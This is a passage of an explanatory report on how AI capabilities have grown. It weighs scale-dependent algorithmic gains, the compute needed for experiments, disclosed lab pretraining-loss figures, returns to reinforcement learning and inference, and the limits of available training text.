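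The Chinchilla correction also saved more compute at larger scale, although it changed nothing inside the model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this saving rather than measuring it. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula was correct and that developers had been dividing their compute between model size and data as the 2020 scaling law advised, then worked out how much less compute the better proportions would have needed for the same loss. With the formula's original constants, their equation gives a reduction factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the factors are about 1.1, 2.4 and 8, so the gain is smaller but still grows with scale.

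Gundlach and colleagues then extended both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. They also added an estimate for mixture of experts, which they took from other studies.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer, in the proportions of 2020 | 352× | 72% |
| Proportions of 2020 to Chinchilla proportions | 3.7× | 16% |
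| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the decade's inventions together yield a gain of about 20-fold, while hardware following Moore's law would have improved about 32-fold in ten years. A developer who stayed at that scale would have gained more from better chips than from better methods.

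The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, all built in the same way. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

### How far the experiments reach

The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. Training one took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule, so the reconstruction extends the trend by almost five orders of magnitude. The final experiments ran for three days on eight GPUs of a type released in 2017. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who discussed the work with its lead author, describes the extrapolation as heroic and the project as short of compute.

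Small errors in the exponents therefore have large effects on the estimated gain. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. An earlier conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The share of the gain due to scale-dependent changes hardly moved between versions, from close to 90% to 88%, and it stayed above half in all the tests of the exponents.

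At the compute levels of 2017, the fitted curves put the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold. Independent estimates give this some support. Ho and colleagues had estimated 60-fold from historical models, and Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 FLOP. The LSTMs may still have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Poor settings can make a method look worse than it is. For example, researchers long considered plain gradient descent inherently worse than newer optimisers for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made it perform nearly as well.

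The 88% is also a share of only the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, which falls short of the 22,000-fold total they set out to explain by a factor of 6.5. If scale-independent improvements made up that whole gap, the two scale-dependent changes would account for 72% of the larger total. Better data could explain part of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates of up to a threefold gain from data, but they ran no experiments on it and left it out of their total. The scale-dependent share could also be higher than they estimate, because they counted mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites later work in which that gain grows with compute.

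A more serious limit of the LSTM result is the period it covers. Nearly three quarters of the reconstructed gain comes from a switch that developers made around 2018. Frontier language models have been Transformers ever since, so the weakness of LSTMs can't explain why a Transformer from 2025 needs less compute than one from 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold gain a year by comparing recent models with one another, so the LSTM result has little effect on that estimate. Ho makes a similar point with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data, and notes that models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute.

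Among the newer methods used in recent models, reinforcement learning (RL) is probably scale-dependent too, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, and small models may almost never succeed. But Forethought found no study that measures how the gain from RL changes with compute, and calls the matter "deeply uncertain".

Whether better methods depend on more compute affects proposals to limit the size of training runs. Forethought cites a draft international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold each year, which would soon make a fixed cap too high. If most gains from better methods appear only in larger runs, a cap would stay effective for longer. The catch-up estimates in the previous section weaken this argument, because developers have repeatedly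 matched existing models with a small fraction of the compute, and a cap on the size of runs would not stop them from doing so again.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to run experiments to discover even a method that works equally well at every scale. Many ideas fail only when researchers try them in a large model. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, has said that such ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A company that can afford only small tests will adopt some of these ideas by mistake.

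Small runs may also miss good methods. If a new method gains little in a small run, it is hard to tell apart from a well-tuned version of the old one, while in a large run even a poor implementation may win clearly. Forethought argues that Transformers would now be nearly impossible to overlook, because even a badly built one would beat an LSTM at today's scale.

The Chinchilla correction fits this account. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that it came only in 2022 because the mistake cost little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs. Porian and colleagues later traced the error to details that mattered mostly in small models, so researchers could in principle have found it earlier and more cheaply.

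A shortage of compute can also push researchers towards better methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek, whose limited hardware led it to publish methods that gave frontier performance without frontier compute. This shows that a developer can do well with less compute than its rivals, but DeepSeek might have found at least as many methods if it had had more compute.

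### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues built the need for experiments into a forecast of METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute and A is the compute efficiency of current methods, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find, and each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more experimental compute than the last. In that case, if E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If E stops growing, progress in methods gradually slows towards zero.

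Whitfill and colleagues add that the horizon and the total compute for research and training have both grown at steady rates since 2019, and they assume that experiments and training runs keep constant shares of that total. It follows that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate halves the horizon's. Part of that slowdown occurs because methods, which supply 46% of the horizon's growth, also improve more slowly. If methods kept improving at their old pace, the horizon's growth would slow by only 27%.

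The main model's most important assumption is that only compute limits research, so adding researchers, whether human or AI, would make no difference. This rules out a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems keep improving AI methods with no additional hardware. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers as a second input. The result is unchanged if growth in the number of researchers slows along with growth in compute, but if it doesn't slow, methods improve faster and the slowdown is milder.

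Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which uses the same method at different sizes. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. This rose to 95% after correcting for the smaller Llama models having trained on far more text per parameter. The largest models showed some signs of levelling off, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive. The test covers only the first equation, so it supports the link between effective compute and the horizon but does not show whether research needs compute more than it needs people.

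The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Models would then reach a horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay would be seven years for the same horizon at 80% reliability, which models reach later. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

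Progress since then has been faster than either path. The forecast started from a doubling time of seven months, but by November 2026 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported one of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so at that pace models would reach it in the second half of 2027, before the forecast's slowdown begins. In the forecast's model, a doubling time about half as long requires compute to grow about twice as fast. If compute didn't grow that fast, something the model leaves out has been speeding up progress, possibly AI systems' work on their own successors. The forecast's dates are therefore a poor guide, though a compute slowdown could still delay progress.

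### Davidson's reply

Whether methods can improve without more compute matters most for whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. Many models of such an explosion depend on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Improvements speed up further improvements if r is above 1, but diminishing returns make progress fade if r is below 1. Scale-dependent methods can make past values of r look too high, because part of the measured gain came from larger training runs, which would not be available if hardware stayed fixed.

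Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts this argument in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) but considers the effect small. The inflation is large when a study compares today's methods with those of many years ago, because compute has grown enormously since. But Davidson thinks AI companies compare their newest methods with those of a few months or a year earlier, when training runs were only slightly smaller.

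He illustrates this with invented numbers. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP, and in 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the apparent gain is about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company can use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold, so the original figure was too high, but by less than an order of magnitude.

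This answers the objection that old baselines inflate the rate of progress. Last year's methods were already Transformers, so their growing advantage over LSTMs never enters the calculation. But the correction in Davidson's example would lower r by about a quarter, because growth rates depend on logarithms and the logarithm of 2.5 is about a quarter smaller than that of 3.3. A value of 1.2 would drop below the threshold. Tadepalli, using a different model, found an explosion in 49% of simulations and attributed 45% of the uncertainty to the pace of efficiency progress. With the odds so even, a correction of a quarter could change the answer, though more frequent measurements would make the correction smaller.

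The reply also does not address how much compute experiments need. With fixed hardware, a large population of AI researchers would have to share the same chips, and each would have little compute for testing ideas. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a conversation between Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, raises this problem for methods that are useful only at large scale. In his notes for Forethought, Tillman allows that scale dependence could also help. If each level of compute makes a new set of methods worth finding, AI researchers who start from a much higher level might have more to discover than past progress suggests.

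Davidson's argument rests on a guess about how companies measure their progress. He asks them to publish the comparison in his example, between new methods run at the previous year's compute and the old methods' scaling curve. Outsiders can't make that comparison because they have neither the curves nor the compute.

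## What do the labs' own figures show?

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published previously undisclosed figures for the pretraining loss of their models over several years. Loss at OpenAI barely changed between early 2023 and late 2025, although its models became much more capable. It then began to fall quickly. Anthropic also disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less training compute than outsiders had assumed. These figures suggest that bigger pretraining runs do not explain most of the recent progress. They don't show how much came from using more compute for RL, inference and the experiments behind better methods.

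### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki published figures for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested the pretrained version of each model on a fixed sample of its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Later models had losses below 0.8, and one with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

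These losses are in nats, so a loss of 0.99 is equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 to a choice among 2.1. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.97.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the loss data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

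The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the baseline. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, a drop that takes more than three and a half years on the slower line. After that, apart from GPT-4.5, the curve was almost flat. The reasoning model o3, released two years after GPT-4, had a loss of 0.902. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The fall in 2026 was far more than seven times as fast as during that plateau, but it was not exceptional compared with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

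OpenAI's pretraining methods may also have kept improving while the curve stayed flat, because a company can use a better method to reach the same loss with a smaller model, which costs less to train and run. The chart gives release dates but no compute, so readers can't tell whether this happened or the methods stopped improving. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP.

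### Why loss fell faster in 2026

More compute is one possible cause. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written around the time of Grok 4 and GPT-5, predicted that the first one-gigawatt data centre campuses for a single AI company, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, would be finished in 2026. That timing is consistent with this explanation, but OpenAI has not published how much compute its new models used.

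The scaling laws give only a rough estimate of the compute needed. If loss fell from 0.90 to 0.80, and the reducible part shrinks with compute as in the corrected Chinchilla formula, the estimate depends on how much of the loss on OpenAI's code is irreducible, which nobody outside the company knows.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss, before and after | Growth in effective compute needed |
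|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 to 0.60 | 2.4× |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.30 | 5× |
| 0.7 | 0.20 to 0.10 | 49× |

A year of the usual growth in compute could supply a fivefold increase without new methods, but a 49-fold increase would almost certainly need better methods too.

Pachocki seems to give new methods much of the credit, since he writes that a "similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could arrive as soon as 2027. Better data may also have contributed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency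 grew about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, and data accounted for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The experiment shows that data can matter this much, but it covers only public data and small models, so the share at OpenAI may have been different.

The acceleration could also be partly an artefact of the test, a concern the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. A small sample makes each loss imprecise, but every model is tested on the same code, so much of the error cancels out when models are compared. The narrowness of the sample is a bigger problem. A developer who trains on more code, or on code that resembles OpenAI's own, will lower this loss without improving the model much at anything else.

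A change of tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, may have distorted the earlier part of the curve. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens and a model's loss on it is 0.90 nats per token, or 900 nats in total. If a new tokeniser splits the same passage into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model will have a loss of 1.00 nats per token. The switch could therefore have hidden real progress during the plateau after GPT-4. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had gone back to shorter tokens.

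Measures of ability did not accelerate as much as loss did. The Swedish news site Techkoll described METR's hypothesis about the reason in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so a gain in pretraining need not produce an equal gain on tests that let a model reason at length. The mathematics results suggest that at least part of the improvement was real, because a model doesn't solve hard mathematical problems just by getting better at predicting OpenAI's code. The published data aren't enough to determine how much of the improvement came from compute, methods or data.

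Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time. Kaplan published the company's curve in December in response to Pachocki, but Anthropic measures loss on its own code. Kaplan warned that only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, according to the Japanese news site oaoage in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

### GPT-4.5 and the models that overtook it

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the clearest test of bigger pretraining at the frontier. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, its team thought of pretraining as compression and trusted loss more than benchmarks. In this view, even a small improvement in loss could change a model's behaviour a great deal.

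The large run lowered the loss, but o3, which came out two months later with a worse loss, was more capable. Kaplan compares the models on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index of scores on many capability tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Equally likely choices | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

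GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so scaling up pretraining still helped. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had nearly equal losses, which suggests that OpenAI built them on the same pretrained model or very similar ones. It then used RL to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering.

Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. Radar Digital adds that the results came from different test configurations, so a gap of a few points may mean little. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to explain that way.

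These comparisons don't show that RL could replace pretraining. GPT-4.5 did not reason at length as o3 did, and nobody has published a score for GPT-4.5 after the same RL. Applying that RL to GPT-4.5, the stronger pretrained model, might have produced a better model than either. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. That is a fair reading of the losses, though a cheaper model with the same loss is also progress.

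### How the returns to RL scale

In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, but in RL it may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and receive a single pass-or-fail grade, which contains at most 1 bit of information. The compute RL needs also depends on how often the model succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has to write about 1,000 solutions for each success that training can reinforce, while a better pretrained model that succeeds once in ten attempts needs only about ten. Lower pretraining loss can therefore greatly reduce the compute RL needs.

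Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance grows with RL compute. The share of test problems that a model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling that the share approaches. M is the compute at which the model has achieved half of its possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has achieved 9% of its possible gain at a tenth of M, 50% at M, 91% at ten times M and 99% at a hundred times M.

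In the middle of this curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar amount, which would look like the log-linear climb Microsoft AI described for its own RL system. Near the ceiling, more compute adds almost nothing. Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the training recipe raised the ceiling, while others mainly affected how quickly the model approached it. They also predicted the outcome of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part. RL is therefore predictable enough for a developer to scale by brute force, but only up to a limit set by the recipe, the problems and the pretrained model.

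RL compute could also grow unusually fast at first because it started from a low level. If a company uses 1% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, it can increase RL compute 100-fold while only doubling its total compute. Another 100-fold increase would then multiply the total by about 50. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that this rapid early growth may explain why METR's time horizon has grown faster. It estimates that, if the effect ended soon, the gain would equal less than a year of progress at the longer-term rate. Growth in the time horizon has not slowed since, so either RL still had room to grow or another factor was sustaining the growth.

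### How the returns to inference scale

A developer can also buy better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer. The simplest way is to try repeatedly. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred and more than 99.99% in a thousand. Repeated attempts help only if something can pick out the correct one, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. They don't help with problems the model has no chance of solving.

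Reasoning models can use extra computation more cleverly, by checking earlier steps and changing course, but the returns still diminish. Charts that OpenAI published when it introduced o1 in September 2024 show the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rising roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, whether that compute was used for reinforcement learning or for answering.

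A developer pays for training once but for inference every time the model is used. At 2 operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 100,000 tokens per answer would need 2 × 10^16 FLOP for each answer. A billion such answers a day would use as much compute in five days as a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

A gain that depends on ever longer answers could become too expensive to continue. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that most recent gains are probably not of this kind in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, which considers what models cost to run on METR's tasks. One reader proposed comparing how fast inference costs double with how fast the time horizon doubles. A person's wages for a task grow in proportion to its length, so if a model's cost grows more slowly than the length of the tasks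 it can do, the model is getting cheaper relative to the person it could replace.

### Brute force in another place?

AI capabilities began improving faster around the time labs moved to reasoning models. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested eight kinds of trend on four measures of ability. On three of the measures, a separate line for reasoning models fit best, starting higher and rising two to three times as fast as the line for other models.

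The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can grade answers. RL may therefore have improved performance less on tasks that are hard to grade.

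In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the trend by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist thinks both companies may have had the same one-time speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different dates. If so, Anthropic's later jump is weaker evidence that AI systems had begun to accelerate AI research.

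Only some of this is brute force. Teaching models to reason through RL was a new method, and it made much better use of existing pretrained models. Running the same RL recipe with ten times the compute is brute force, as is asking a finished model for a thousand attempts instead of ten. During the transition, companies did both at once. Epoch AI notes that heavier RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months, so it cannot separate their effects in its trends. Anyone who counts only pretraining compute will attribute the whole gain to better methods, including the part that came from more computation.

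### Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 FLOP, a threshold used in some laws on frontier AI. He added that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high.

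According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the limit includes RL. Anthropic therefore did not keep its total low by moving compute from pretraining into RL. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of undisclosed models, replied to the post that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26.

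Nesov's estimates show how far off outsiders could be. He had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he cut his estimate of their active parameters from 650 billion to about 450 billion and halved his estimate of the hardware Anthropic had used to train them. He had inferred the earlier figures from prices, profit margins and chip speeds, and each of these steps involves an assumption about how efficiently Anthropic uses its hardware. The precision of the arithmetic was also uncertain. Newer chips can perform far more 8-bit operations per second than 16-bit ones, so an outsider who knows how many chips were used will still miscalculate the FLOP if they guess the wrong format.

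Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That could be true even if training runs are small, provided Anthropic uses much of its compute to find better methods. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that spending goes to serving customers, and the figures don't separate it from research.

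Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, considers how much such spending might matter. METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling labour alone, for example by giving researchers better AI assistants, speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46. Doubling compute as well raises the factor to 2. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If Anthropic did this, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives rather than a record of its research compute, but it shows how compute could drive progress without appearing in the size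 of any training run.

### What becomes of the outside estimates

An error in estimated compute changes the share of progress credited to compute when the error grows over time, as it would if analysts kept extending an old trend after a company had stopped following it. If outsiders overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the estimated growth between models would still be correct, and the share would not change.

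As a rough calculation, if GPT-4 used 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 and a frontier Claude model used 10^26 in the middle of 2026, compute grew tenfold in a little over three years, or about twofold a year. With Epoch AI's figure of a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, compute would account for 28% of the progress, compared with 47% if compute had grown at the usual fivefold a year. For a larger model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which Nesov considers possible for Fable 5.0, the share would be 37%. Both results compare models from different companies, and the GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate. Still, they are consistent with Kaplan's view that methods have recently contributed more than the size of training runs.

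OpenAI's losses add to the doubts about the estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, on which the MIT study's headline result depends. That estimate implies about 400 times GPT-4's compute, yet the loss on code fell only from 0.91 to 0.876. A later model reached 0.76, so the irreducible loss cannot be higher than that. Even if it were exactly 0.76, about 4 times the effective compute would explain the fall under the corrected Chinchilla exponents. If the new tokeniser raised the later losses by 5%, the figure would be about 19 times. Either GPT-4.5 used much less compute than estimated, or the extra compute reduced its loss on code far less than the formula implies. GPT-4.5 may have improved more on other kinds of text.

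The disclosures do not refute the MIT study as a whole. Its data end in March 2025 and its main analysis leaves out reasoning models, while Kaplan's limit applies to models released in 2026. Most of the study's 809 models were also far from the frontier, and many have published sizes and token counts. Random errors in the remaining compute figures would work against the study's conclusion, because they flatten the fitted relation between compute and scores, making compute look less useful than it is. Overestimates concentrated in the newest and largest models would have the opposite effect, and Kaplan's statement and OpenAI's losses give the most reason to doubt the compute figures for those models.

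## What does the training data cost, and is it running out?

Developers copy most of their pretraining text from the web and pay almost nothing for it, and most of the people who wrote it have received nothing. The supply of usable public text is finite, but a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs only a small part of it, unless the developer trains a small model for very long. That is more compute than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. Developers spend their data budgets mostly on other kinds of data, such as examples written by experts and practice tasks for RL. The leading companies spend billions of dollars on these, but far more on compute.

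### What better data contributes

Patel and Han's experiment, described in the previous section, is the most direct public measurement of what data contributes. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, while better training recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest text collection, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Newer collections such as Ultra-FineWeb start from scrapes of the whole web and use a trained classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. Newer data helped old and new recipes by similar amounts, since adding an effect for the data to an effect for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores, which supports multiplying the two gains. However,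 most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. If the classifiers favour pages that resemble the questions, part of the 12-fold gain applies only to such tests.

Patel and Han doubt that data matters as much for large models. A small model has little capacity and wastes some of it on junk, they argue, while a large one has room for almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large run would have to repeat it dozens of times. They also argue that the experiment understates the value of better recipes, which mainly helped by making large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable and within memory limits.

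Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether large models need filtering. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, the open archive of web pages behind most public training collections, and made five filtered versions of it. The strictest kept 2.1% of the tokens. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, after many passes over the text. Some even improved when the researchers added documents with the words in random order. (A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together.)

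But unfiltered text works better only with a great deal of compute. Mohri and colleagues predict that a full unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens could overtake RefinedWeb, a moderately strict filter, at about 10^30 FLOP, which is 10,000 times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. Filtering should therefore remain useful for some time, although the best filter probably becomes looser as compute grows.

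### How much text there is

The best-known forecast of when public text will run out is *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2022, revised 2024). They estimated the size of the web that search engines index. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, the median estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

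To estimate the usable stock, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of this text without hurting performance, and that repeating that portion would make it worth three to five times its size. The midpoints of these ranges give about 400 trillion tokens, which matches their result. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised forecast, gives about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

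The largest training datasets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. The forecast, based on this trend and a projection of future compute, was that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Such a run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers trained on more text than the Chinchilla ratio calls for, this would happen about a year earlier.

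*大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an October 2026 article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, still gave the range as 2026 to 2032. But the largest runs are probably smaller than the forecast assumed. Under the 6ND rule, a run with training compute C and r tokens per parameter needs D = √(rC/6) tokens of text.

| Tokens per parameter | Tokens needed for 10^26 FLOP | Compute at which one run needs 400 trillion tokens |
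|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 18 trillion | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 100 | 41 trillion | 1 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 2,000 | 183 trillion | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

At the Chinchilla ratio, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses less than 5% of the stock. The last row shows the extreme case, in which Patel and Han write that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much text per parameter to make them cheap to run. At that ratio, a run with the same compute needs almost half the stock, and one with five times the compute needs all of it. So building small models that are cheap to run could make text scarce well before it limits the largest models.

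New writing will add little to the supply. Web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold, according to figures cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). A growing share of the new text also comes from AI. The Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of the web pages published since ChatGPT's launch, according to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026).

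Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text. Using all of it would violate users' privacy and, because demand grows so fast, would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Hiring people to write new text would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

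The shortage is also much closer in some languages than in others. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content. If its share of tokens is similar, the indexed web holds about 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering. China's government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. A model can learn facts and skills from text in other languages, so the shortage affects its knowledge of Chinese writing and culture more than its general ability.

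### How far repetition goes

Developers can train a model on the same text more than once, and each complete pass is called an epoch. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises an influential 2023 study, which found that training for up to about four epochs did almost no harm. Further epochs helped until about the sixteenth, and those after the 40th brought no gain.

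Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained a model for several epochs on a fixed text and asked how much fresh text would have given the same loss in one pass. The value of a repeated token is

η = (fresh tokens needed − unique tokens) / repeated tokens.

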